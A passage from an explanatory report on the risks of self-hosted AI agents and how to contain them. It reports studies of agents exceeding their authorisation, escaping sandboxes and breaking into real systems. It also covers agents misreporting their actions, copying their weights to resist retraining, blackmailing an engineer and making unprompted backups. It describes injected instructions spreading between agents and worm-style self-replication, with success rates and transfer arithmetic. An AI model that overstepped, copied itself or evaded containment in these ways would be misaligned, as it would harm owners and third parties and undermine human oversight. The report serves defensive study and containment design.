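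Better planning therefore leads to more overreach unless restraint improves too. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 models, most of them open-weight. Each of the 648 tasks offered a permitted way to finish and tempting shortcuts that went beyond the agent's authority. In one example, an agent drafting a follow-up e-mail already had the contact details it needed, but it also searched private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

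| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with an unauthorised step |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 82.9% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% |

No model completed most of its tasks while rarely overstepping. Yet at least one run succeeded without an unauthorised step on 86% of the tasks, so most of them could be done without overstepping. Part of the pattern is to be expected, because an agent that does very little has few chances to overstep. The Qwen models all completed at least 90% of tasks, and the largest of them overstepped least.

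These rates also don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the researchers normally kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B produced half of those trial runs, which may have raised its own rate. The most common violation was reading unnecessary data, which is usually less serious than deleting something.

A second test found no link between ability and overstepping. For *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. They ran four models in three runtimes, with low and high reasoning effort. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Completion rate did not correlate with overstepping across the 24 combinations of model, runtime and effort. GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM 5.3 both completed about 95% of tasks,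 but in the same runtime at high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 10.5% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 26.6%.

Overall, agents overstepped about as often with high reasoning effort (19.1%) as with low (19.3%). In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is only a correlation, but it held for all four models and all three runtimes.

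The two studies are compatible. An agent needs a certain level of ability before it can overstep much, and nearly all the models in the second study were well above that level. Above it, differences in training probably matter more than differences in ability. A small local model is not automatically safer. Qwen3.5-4B, which could run on a phone, overstepped in 45% of runs in the first study.

### What developers found in hosted models

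Overreach can also rise or fall from one version to the next in the most capable hosted models. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most could be solved only by escaping it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The share fell to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, close to the 3.3% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, so the fall didn't come from a loss of ability.

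Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test may look safer than it is.

OpenAI's results were the opposite. In September 2026 the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) says that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately report what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had also become less likely to stop before completing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to train an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted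 scope.

In simulated security exercises, the UK's AI Security Institute saw a similar rise. GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised type of cyberattack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was tested fewer times. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards were off and that the model may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently.

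These are all hosted models. The closest evidence for open-weight models comes from the two authorisation studies, but they used different tasks and definitions, so their rates can't be compared with Anthropic's or the institute's. An owner choosing a local model can't assume that its developer has measured and reduced overreach as Anthropic did.

### Locks, vehicles and robots

All of these tests used software tools, so their relevance to physical devices is inferred, but the same three causes would apply. If an owner asks a home agent to make sure a parcel gets inside, the agent could do so by unlocking the front door for the courier, even if the owner would never have agreed to that. A rule such as "don't open the garage while we're away" is the kind of local restriction that compaction tends to drop.

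Physical mistakes are harder to reverse than digital ones. An owner can often recover deleted mail from the trash folder, but can't undo a collision or a theft through an unlocked door. Mistakes can also affect people other than the owner. Reading too much data was the most common violation in Cao and colleagues' tests, and a robot with a camera might do the equivalent by filming guests without their consent.

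A separate controller can limit a robot's speed and force whatever the language model outputs. This reduces the risk of injury from a bad movement, but it doesn't catch a bad choice of task. For example, a robot may move safely while bringing someone the wrong medicine.

Stopping isn't always safe either. An agent that stops halfway through an inbox leaves the remaining mail untouched, but a vehicle that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger. An electronic lock that stops responding may leave a door open or trap someone inside. Designers have to decide in advance what each device does when the agent fails, and build that behaviour into the device rather than in the prompt.

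The agent's information can also be out of date. A tool result may show that the door is locked, but someone could have opened it since. The agent has to check the sensor again before it acts, and even then the sensor can be wrong. Mistakes are also harder to fix on a remote machine. If the agent cuts its own network connection, as in the firewall case, someone may have to travel there to restore it.

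### Are these just permission errors?

A sceptic could argue that most of these losses are ordinary software mistakes. Yue's agent needed only permission to read mail to suggest deletions, but it also had permission to delete. She called it a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety*. A faulty script with the same permission could have emptied the inbox just as quickly. Luo's request was open-ended, and an agent running a security check doesn't need permission to change a firewall.

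The most serious incidents with hosted models also involved faulty permissions. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 security test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI* reports that the models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner left the connection open. A correctly configured test environment would have prevented all three incidents.

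But the models responded differently to the same open connection. Mondaq's *The Containment Failure We Warned About Just Happened Again* reports that one continued after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped. A replay experiment gives stronger evidence that the model matters, because it held the situation constant. Anthropic restarted models from the same point in the record of another incident, in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Mythos 5 attacked again in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

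Tighter permissions would have prevented or limited most of these losses. But many useful tasks require the same access that an agent can misuse, and a fixed permission allows or blocks approved and unapproved deletions alike. Read-only access would have protected Yue's inbox while the agent drew up its list, but she did want mail deleted eventually, so she would then have had to delete the messages herself or give the agent permission to delete them once she had checked them.

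## Can an agent copy itself to other machines and keep running there?

An owner can stop most of the failures described so far by switching off one machine. If the agent had already set up working copies of itself on other machines, someone would have to find and remove every copy.

People use the term "self-replicating AI" for at least three things: text that spreads between agents that each already have their own model and runtime, malware that spreads on its author's instructions, steered by a language model, and a model that copies itself without being told to. The last requires a tendency to replicate as well as the ability, but most experiments test only the ability, by instructing a model to spread and recording how far it gets.

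What an agent can copy depends on where its model runs. The weights of a local model are ordinary files on the owner's disk, so an agent that can run commands can usually copy them. An agent that uses a hosted model can copy only its runtime, instructions and API key. The copy stops working if the provider cancels that key.

### Instructions that pass between agents

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text could spread among OpenClaw agents that share a chat channel. The researchers planted instructions in one agent's configuration and left that agent to persuade a second one to adopt them. A trial counted as a success only if the second agent saved the instructions, acted on them after a restart and then passed them on during a routine conversation. The researchers ran every combination of five models, three routes of infection and three harmful actions 50 times,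 and 63% of the 2,250 trials succeeded.

The rate ranged from 40% for agents using Kimi K2.5 to 84% for those using Minimax M2.5. Malicious skills were the most effective route, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Once an agent had saved the instructions, it never removed them, even after five restarts. Some agents didn't carry out the harmful action but still passed the text on, so an owner could have an infected agent and see no sign of it.

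The researchers also followed chains of infection for up to five hops. Chains that spread through a skill lasted 4.8 hops on average, and those that spread through a web page lasted 4.1, because every agent fetched the same file. Chains of direct messages lasted 3.0 hops because each agent rewrote the message in its own words and gradually weakened it, for example from a coordinator's directive to a peer's suggestion.

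Zhang and colleagues estimated how far such text could spread among 40,000 active OpenClaw agents. If every infected agent meets five others per cycle, it infects 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 of them with the most compliant model and 2.0 with the most resistant. Both numbers are above one, so either would produce an epidemic. But the five contacts are an assumption, and an agent that only talks to its owner has none, so the estimate is more relevant to agents on public forums such as Moltbook. OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations the team examined had the necessary controls switched on.

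This kind of attack spreads text rather than a model, so it can infect only machines that already have an agent. Deleting the text from the agent's configuration ends the infection on that machine, at least until the agent reads the text again.

### Breaking in and installing a copy

Copying a whole agent takes more steps. *RepliBench*, a set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides the job into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on another computer and staying there. The five models they tested in 2025 succeeded at many of the components but did not pose a credible threat. In other early experiments, the agent had access to the target machine from the start.

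Air, Volkov and colleagues combined the break-in and the copying in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), a study for Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California. In a single prompt, they told the agent to break into a named server and install the model, the runtime and the prompt there. The researchers had built the targets, each with one easily exploited flaw and no defences. They counted a run as a success if the copied model answered requests on the new machine.

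| Model in control | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 29 (81%) |

The Qwen models copied themselves. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead of copies of themselves. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures its skill at breaking in and setting up a model.

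Qwen3.6-27B gained full control of the target in 28 of 48 runs and transferred its weights in 27, but got the copy to work in only 16. According to Air and colleagues, runs that failed at this late stage had usually filled the context window or hit a time limit during the transfer. With only 48 runs, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 22% and 47%.

The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.6-27B refused in 11 of 59 runs, and the 122-billion-parameter model in 77 of 124. Leaving out refusals is reasonable for malware that a person releases, because its author can reword the prompt or retrain an open-weight model until it complies. But an unmodified agent given this task would produce fewer copies than the table suggests.

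The researchers also had Qwen3.6-27B spread along a chain of rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave the first agent one prompt, and each copy then attacked the next machine without human help. The third copy was running after 2 hours and 41 minutes. The chain shows that an agent can spread this way, but not that it can do so reliably. If each step had a 33% chance of success, three in a row would succeed about 4% of the time.

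Every machine in the chain had a data-centre graphics card with 80 GB of memory, and the researchers had arranged for each agent to find the next target under a known name. Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle on the real internet to be finding machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough. They also note that real web applications rarely store the kind of login that the test targets did.

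### Copies that share a model

Most machines can't run a capable model, but malware can still use those machines if the model runs elsewhere. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes a worm built this way at the University of Toronto. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. Ordinary worms exploit a fixed list of flaws, so patching those flaws stops them. The Toronto worm used an open-weight model to work out a different attack for each target.

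The test network consisted of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. Each had at least one realistic weakness, and none had active defences. In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm gained administrator rights on an average of 23.1 machines and installed working copies on 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

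These were copies of the agent program, and in the main experiment the worm did not have to copy a model with it. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with graphics processors. The team had 30 graphics processors in total and ran several networks at once, so every copy sent its requests to a shared pool. In a separate test on machines with their own graphics processors, the worm also got the model running in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The 61.8% therefore measures how far agent software can spread when it can reach a model.

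Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no single point of failure, because copies redirect their requests if one model server goes down. But the copies still need at least one working model server. On a network like theirs, cleaning the few infected machines with graphics processors would leave all the other copies without a model, unless they could reach one outside the network.

Single attacks often failed, mostly because the model wrote faulty attack code. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the success rate of a full attack at about 37% (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*). If attempts were independent, five per machine would infect 90% of the network. After a week of retrying, the worm was still stuck well below that, so the model probably failed every time on some machines.

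People had also built tools into the worm's runtime for packing, transferring and starting a copy. With these tools, the worm installed itself on 88% of the machines it controlled. Without them, the model kept making syntax errors. The worm was more flexible in its attacks than in copying itself. The researchers added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended, and gave the worm published information about them. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Owners have less time to install updates if a worm can exploit flaws this soon after they become public.

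Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its own replication experiments on October 12, 2026. In one, an agent had to spread through a simulated network of eight computers. With GLM-5.2 in control, the agent reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*. The other models tested almost always failed.

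GLM-5.2 did not copy itself either. Freedom Bunker (2026), a site hostile to Anthropic, points out that the model ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each target. The researchers had also left the targets open, which made the break-in trivial, and they called the result an "upper bound on real-world success". The experiment is good evidence that a strong model can complete the whole sequence, but it gives little indication of how often that would work against secured machines.

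### What a copy needs

An agent that takes its model along has to move a large file. The transfer time is

*t* = 8 × *S* / *B*

where *S* is the size of the weights in gigabytes, *B* the speed of the connection in gigabits per second and *t* the time in seconds. The weights that Opus 4.6 installed come to 119 GB. At 1 gigabit per second they take 952 seconds, or about 16 minutes, and at 100 megabits per second ten times as long.

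| Model | Size of weights | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Memory to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, 4-bit | 16.8 GB | 22 min | 2 min | one 24 GB gaming card |
| Qwen3.6-27B, full precision | 55.6 GB | 1 h 14 min | 7 min | one 80 GB card |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, as in the Palisade test | 119 GB | 2 h 39 min | 16 min | two 80 GB cards |
| GLM-5.2, 4-bit | about 377 GB | 8 h 22 min | 50 min | at least five 80 GB cards |

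These times assume that nothing else uses the connection. Many home connections upload much more slowly than they download, and at 20 megabits per second, uploading 119 GB would take 13 hours. An agent can avoid the slow upload by having the new machine download an open-weight model from a public site. Some agents in the Palisade study did this without being prompted to.

Memory is a harder limit than transfer time. Even the quantised 27-billion-parameter model needs a good gaming graphics card and won't fit on an ordinary laptop, a phone or a TV box. The server that is easiest to break into may therefore be unable to run the worm's model.

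Several weak devices can pool their memory to run a model. Anthropic's researchers connected 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran Gemma4-26B-A4B across them. This mixture-of-experts model needs about 13 GB at 4 bits per parameter, or less than 1 GB per box. Freedom Bunker reports a speed of 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 tokens a day. The boxes would need eight and a half hours to generate the output for the 20-round task that takes an RTX 5090 a few minutes.

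In a further test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, from small boards to desktop computers. Unfamiliar hardware is therefore not much of a barrier, even for a small model. Speed is a bigger barrier. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), a worm on such weak devices could take days to complete parts of the process.

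### How fast copies could multiply

A worm keeps spreading only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, each copy would have to find more than three suitable targets. When copies of the larger Qwen model had to launch the next attack themselves, 6% of runs produced a working copy. At that rate, each copy would need about 17 targets.

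If the number of infected devices doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *N*₀ is the number at the start. Anthropic's researchers expect "a doubling time of days" for a worm on household devices. For comparison, the botnet Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that people built without any such agent, included more than 1.8 million Android devices, as Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports. Growing from 15 boxes to that size takes about 17 doublings.

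| Doubling time | From 15 devices to 1.8 million |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 17 days |
| 3 days | 51 days |
| 7 days | 118 days |

Actual growth would be slower, because the formula assumes that vulnerable devices never run out and that nobody cleans infected ones. In the Toronto experiment, the number of copies rose at a roughly steady rate at first and then levelled off, but that network was too small to support strong conclusions about the internet.

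Clean-up makes a large difference to a slow worm. NDTV cites a 92% clearance rate within 14 days for the earlier Mirai botnet when internet providers quarantined and notified infected customers. At a constant rate, that halves the number of infected devices every 3.8 days. Under such a campaign, a worm that would otherwise double every four days would shrink, and one that would otherwise double every three days would take about two weeks. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that all providers take part and that cleaned devices stay clean.

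### Do models try to copy themselves?

In the Palisade, Toronto and Anthropic experiments, people told the agents to spread. None of them shows that a model wants to.

Other studies have tested whether models try to copy themselves without being told to. In a 2025 study cited by Air and colleagues, more than half of the models tried to replicate while managing a cluster of servers under operational pressure. In another study, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents describing developers' plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given a chance to copy its weights out, it did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that Claude Opus 4 made backups of itself unprompted in a test where it had reason to believe it was already running on an outside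 machine.

In each case, the researchers had supplied both a motive and an opportunity. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though the models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. So current models can copy themselves under pressure in a contrived situation, but there is little sign that they tend to do it otherwise.

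Air and colleagues think such a drive could still develop. Developers increasingly train models to pursue goals over long periods, and an agent is more likely to reach such a goal if it keeps running and has more computers. Training might therefore reward self-preservation even if nobody intended it. The argument depends on whether a model generalises from "finish this task" to "stay running whatever happens". Developers can also reward models for stopping when they should, and the large differences in overreach between otherwise similar models suggest that this training has an effect.

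A self-hosted agent could also copy itself without any interest in its own survival. Suppose an owner asks an agent to keep a website monitor running at all times, and the agent has the password to a rented server. Installing a copy of itself there would be a sensible backup, and the owner might never have thought to forbid it. The agent would be overreaching, just as it would by changing the firewall during a security check, but in this case the owner might shut down the original without knowing about the copy.

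The real break-ins by Claude models fit this pattern better than they fit a drive to escape. Anthropic has since found a fourth, from January 2026. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible to complete and tried eight times to leave it, but had no way to do so. It then looked for other ways to finish and broke into an outside company's machine. It considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated party in only 1% of its reasoning blocks. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, and they were trying to complete the exercise, not to set themselves up elsewhere.

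### What has turned up outside laboratories

In September 2026, the security company Cisco Talos described CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that lets language models direct an attack. Fetterman (2026), in *The Closed Quorum*, calls it the first publicly documented program of its type. Once on a machine, it tries to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets without further commands from a person. It queries up to four commercial models about what to do next and carries out the action that wins their vote.

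Fetterman found no confirmation that anyone had used it on a victim. The publicly distributed version contained placeholders instead of access keys for the models, so Talos could analyse its code but not watch a full attack. Traces in the program led to posts on criminal forums about stolen payment cards, which suggests its developer meant it for real use.

The model-steered malware CLOSEDQUORUM carries no model of its own. It depends on DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google Gemini as hosted services, and each provider can block the keys it uses. The attack agent that Symantec's decoy captured also relied on borrowed models. For a criminal, borrowing or stealing access to a model is still much easier than moving 17 GB or more to a victim's computer and hoping it has a suitable graphics card.

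Kimwolf shows that criminals can already take over more than a million household devices with conventional malware, so an AI worm would have plenty of weak targets. Nobody has yet documented an agent that both spreads through real networks and brings its own model. In October 2026 Anthropic's researchers wrote that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator", although agents were getting better at the individual steps.

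### Is the alarm premature?

Several security experts think the danger has been overstated. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the test environments in such studies to "soft jelly" and expects the results to look far less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring (Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*). Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Anthropic's post an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Anthropic sells closed models and competes with the developers of open ones, so its interest in the subject is partly commercial.

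Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, argues in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that large models like Claude Mythos need too much computing power to replicate feasibly. He adds that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would attract attention. He worries more about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks.

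Air and colleagues reply that the trend matters more than current limits. On their test, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of runs, Opus 4.5 in 16% and Opus 4.6 in 81%. The first and last of these models were released nine months apart. The success rate of the open-weight Qwen model with 35 billion parameters rose from zero to 13% in one generation. They also doubt that defenders would react in time. A copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while a 2024 estimate put the median time for companies to detect an intrusion at ten days. Large file transfers and new model servers are also normal at any company that works with AI.

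Later results support their view of the trend. By July, CAISI rated the cyber skills of the open-weight GLM-5.2 as similar to those of Opus 4.6, the model that succeeded in 81% of Palisade's runs. GLM-5.2 is far too large for household devices, but small models are catching up quickly. Anthropic's researchers project that a model small enough for cheap devices could reach the necessary level by the end of 2026. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that Anthropic expects small models that copy their own weights to follow soon after. The projection is a rough extrapolation from past progress. So far, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters have managed many of the steps but struggled with the full sequence.

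Watkins's objection about size holds for the largest models, but it is much weaker for a useful model that fits into 17 GB. O'Reilly's objection still stands, because rising scores against undefended targets don't show how a model would perform against defended ones. That is less reassuring for owners of home computers or TV boxes, because usually no one monitors their networks. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology considers autonomous spread a reasonable scenario to study and says its likelihood is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

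## How can a self-hosted agent be contained?

Training can make a model harder to deceive and less likely to overstep, but it gives no guarantee. Containment means assuming that the model could make any tool call next, and limiting the damage that call can do. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as a completely untrusted component for this reason. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security design for agents, goes further and assumes that every agent will eventually turn malicious and can mount sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism. Limits built on these assumptions also help against mistakes, because a rule that blocks deletion works whatever the reason for the attempt.

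### The runtime as an operating system

On an ordinary computer, a program can't read a file from the disk by itself. It makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel then checks whether the user who started the program may open the file. This check works the same way even if the user has fallen for a phishing e-mail.

Pirch and colleagues compare the model to this gullible user. A tool call corresponds to a system call, and the runtime has the kernel's job of refusing calls that break the rules. Skills correspond to programs, the message list to working memory, and the agent's files to the disk.

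Current runtimes fall short of this standard. An operating system keeps each program's memory separate, whereas an agent's tools share one message list. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a fresh context with only the data it needs, and giving each person who shares an agent a separate session and workspace. A kernel also runs with privileges that ordinary programs lack, so those programs can't switch off its checks. In many agents, the checks, tools and file access run with the same privileges, so a misbehaving tool can tamper with the checks.

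A kernel can check whether a user is allowed to delete a file, but not whether anyone wanted it deleted. A runtime likewise can't check whether the owner intended an agent's action, so it helps most to withhold dangerous permissions from the agent.

### Separate accounts and machines

The simplest barrier is to run the agent under a separate user account on the same computer, so that the operating system keeps it out of the owner's documents and saved browser passwords. This costs nothing, but it doesn't limit what the agent does over the network or with any mail or bank access the owner gives it. A flaw in the kernel can also give an ordinary account administrator rights.

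A separate machine, such as an old mini PC, protects the owner's main computer from that last risk, because the two don't share a kernel. It doesn't protect the owner's mail or bank account. The machine can also try to connect to everything else on the home network, so putting it on a guest network is safer. If the agent uses a model on the main computer, the owner has to allow one connection from that network, to the model server.

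### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

A process sandbox restricts one program at a time. IronClaw, for example, runs tools as WebAssembly, a code format in which a program can call only the functions that its host provides. A tool can't open a file unless IronClaw provides a function for that. This protection doesn't cover tools that IronClaw reaches through a separate tool server.

A container encloses a group of programs. Docker, the best-known container software, relies on two features of the Linux kernel. Namespaces give the programs inside their own view of files, processes and network connections, and control groups cap their use of memory and processor time. An agent in a container can install software or delete files without affecting the rest of the computer, but its system calls still go to the computer's own kernel.

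Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the agent's programs and the host's kernel. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles most system calls itself, so the agent's programs have much less contact with the host's kernel. A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel, and the processor helps keep it separate from the host. Lu and colleagues count 37 published flaws in Docker over ten years, five of them rated above 9 on a 10-point severity scale, and only one in gVisor. Far more people use and examine Docker, so the difference in safety is probably smaller than the difference in these counts.

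Stronger isolation makes it harder for the agent to work with the owner's files and programs. An agent in a virtual machine can't edit the document on the owner's screen unless the owner shares a folder with it, and the agent can then access everything in that folder. None of these barriers protects what the owner puts inside them. An agent that has the owner's mail password can forward the owner's mail to a stranger even if it can't escape its virtual machine.

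### How strong is a shared kernel?

In October 2026, an automated system using an unreleased OpenAI model produced 948 working Linux exploits at about $1,279 each, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). Each exploit gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. Hackaday points out that this kind of flaw can also give that control to a process in a sandbox, because a container depends on the kernel it shares with the host.

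Some of the 948 exploits would probably fail inside a container, but an attacker needs only one that works. The exploits ran from an ordinary account on a desktop system, and containers usually block some of the system calls and devices that such an account can use. On a hardened kernel with less code exposed to attack, OpenAI's system produced only 21 exploits, but OpenAI also spent far less on that test. Each exploit cost about $1,570, less than 25% more than on the standard kernel, so hardening helped less than the drop in exploits suggests.

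Few attackers have a model like this, but they don't need one to exploit a flaw that is already public. Attackers exploited at least one such flaw, nicknamed Copy Fail, in 2026, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker*. SecurityWeek reports that agents at OpenAI did this too in July, when they found a known kernel flaw in the machine they were running on, adapted a published exploit and used it to gain higher privileges.

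Installing updates promptly is therefore essential, but it doesn't close the gap completely. When OpenAI's ten-day scan and analysis ended, kernel developers had patched 61 of the flaws. Fixes then take time to reach users. Hackaday describes another serious kernel flaw that the developers fixed in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their systems as vulnerable on October 31.

That flaw is unusual because attackers can trigger it over the network without logging in. Most kernel flaws help only an attacker who can already run code on the machine, so the right barrier depends mainly on the agent's tools. If the agent has a shell or installs skills that include programs, a shared-kernel container protects well against accidents and crude malware but poorly against a capable attacker. OpenAI's researchers recommend extra isolation with tools such as gVisor or Firecracker, which runs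 small virtual machines. If the agent has only a few fixed tools and can't run code of its own, an up-to-date container may be enough.

### Files, network addresses and passwords

An agent should have access only to the folders it needs, with only the permissions it needs. For example, the owner can let it add documents to an archive but not overwrite them, a permission that ClawLess calls "append". The files that set the agent's limits need the most protection, because an agent that can edit its configuration can remove its other restrictions. Restricting file access still leaves the contents of the shared folders exposed. A harmful file that the agent saves there can also cause damage when the owner later opens it outside the sandbox.

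Egress filtering limits the outside addresses and accounts that a program may contact. A firewall outside the sandbox allows connections to listed addresses and blocks all others. This stops the agent from uploading data to an attacker's server or downloading an exploit from one. But data can still leave through any service on the list. In the tests by Pirch and colleagues, NemoClaw's filter blocked an arbitrary web request, yet the agent could still message a stranger, presumably because the message went through Telegram, which the agent was already using. The owner also needs a rule about accounts, such as one that lets the agent write to a single chat. The same limits must cover the browser, e-mail, the shell and every skill, or an attacker will use whichever route is open.

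A fixed list of addresses forces a choice between an agent that can browse freely and one that can read private files. ClawLess avoids this with a rule that depends on what the agent has already done. In simplified form, it is

Read(*file*, *t*) ⇒ □ ¬Write(*socket*)

where *file* is a sensitive file, *t* the time at which the agent reads it, *socket* a connection to the outside, and □ means "at all later times". The agent can browse until it opens a sensitive file, and after that it can't send anything out. With a remote model, this rule would also stop the agent itself, because every round sends the message list to the provider. The owner would have to make an exception for the provider or use a local model.

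Many agents can read the credentials they use, such as passwords and access keys. It is safer to keep these in a separate program, a proxy, outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request without the credential, and the proxy checks the request, adds the credential and passes it on. An attacker who controls the model then can't copy the credential and use it elsewhere. The attacker can still misuse the account through the agent while it is running, so the proxy should hold a credential with only the permissions the task needs, such as one that can read mail but not send it.

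### Narrow tools and human approval

A shell lets an agent do almost anything its account allows, and the runtime can't reliably predict a command's effects. A narrow tool does one job and takes arguments that the runtime can check. For example, a tool for filing invoices might accept only a message number and the name of an existing folder.

Pirch and colleagues recommend keeping the list of tools fixed so that a skill can't replace one, and deciding which tools are available for each task. A weather skill, for example, doesn't need access to private e-mail. Attackers can still misuse a tool within its normal function, so a tool that only sends e-mail is dangerous if it can send to any address.

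The runtime can ask the owner before taking an action that nobody can undo, such as paying a bill or deleting the only copy of a file. This works only if the owner reads the question. An agent that does five 20-round tasks a day would ask about 100 questions if it asked before every tool call. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues warn that such prompts lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests without checking them. Pirch and colleagues add that malicious skills can exploit this habit.

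An owner will take approval requests more seriously if they are rare. The runtime can allow harmless actions automatically and forbid those the owner would never want, leaving only a few to ask about. For a payment, the request should show the recipient, the amount and whether the account is new. The runtime should take these details from the tool call, because a deceived model could describe a different payment. It should then execute exactly the call the owner approved. The owner also needs to approve requests somewhere the agent can't reach. If the agent controls a browser logged in to the owner's chat account, it could approve its own request.

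### Keeping the plan away from the data

The limits described so far restrict what a deceived model can do. Another approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. Willison proposed this in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans without seeing untrusted text and another reads that text but has no tools. CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines this pattern with rules about where data may go.

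Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate CaMeL with a very short task. The agent has to find Bob's e-mail address in a chat channel and send Bob the time of a meeting. The planning model sees the owner's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program like this:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address  = ask_reader("Find Bob's e-mail address", messages)
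send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the messages and stores them without showing them to the planning model. It then gives them to the reading model, which returns an address. Finally, the interpreter calls the messaging tool.

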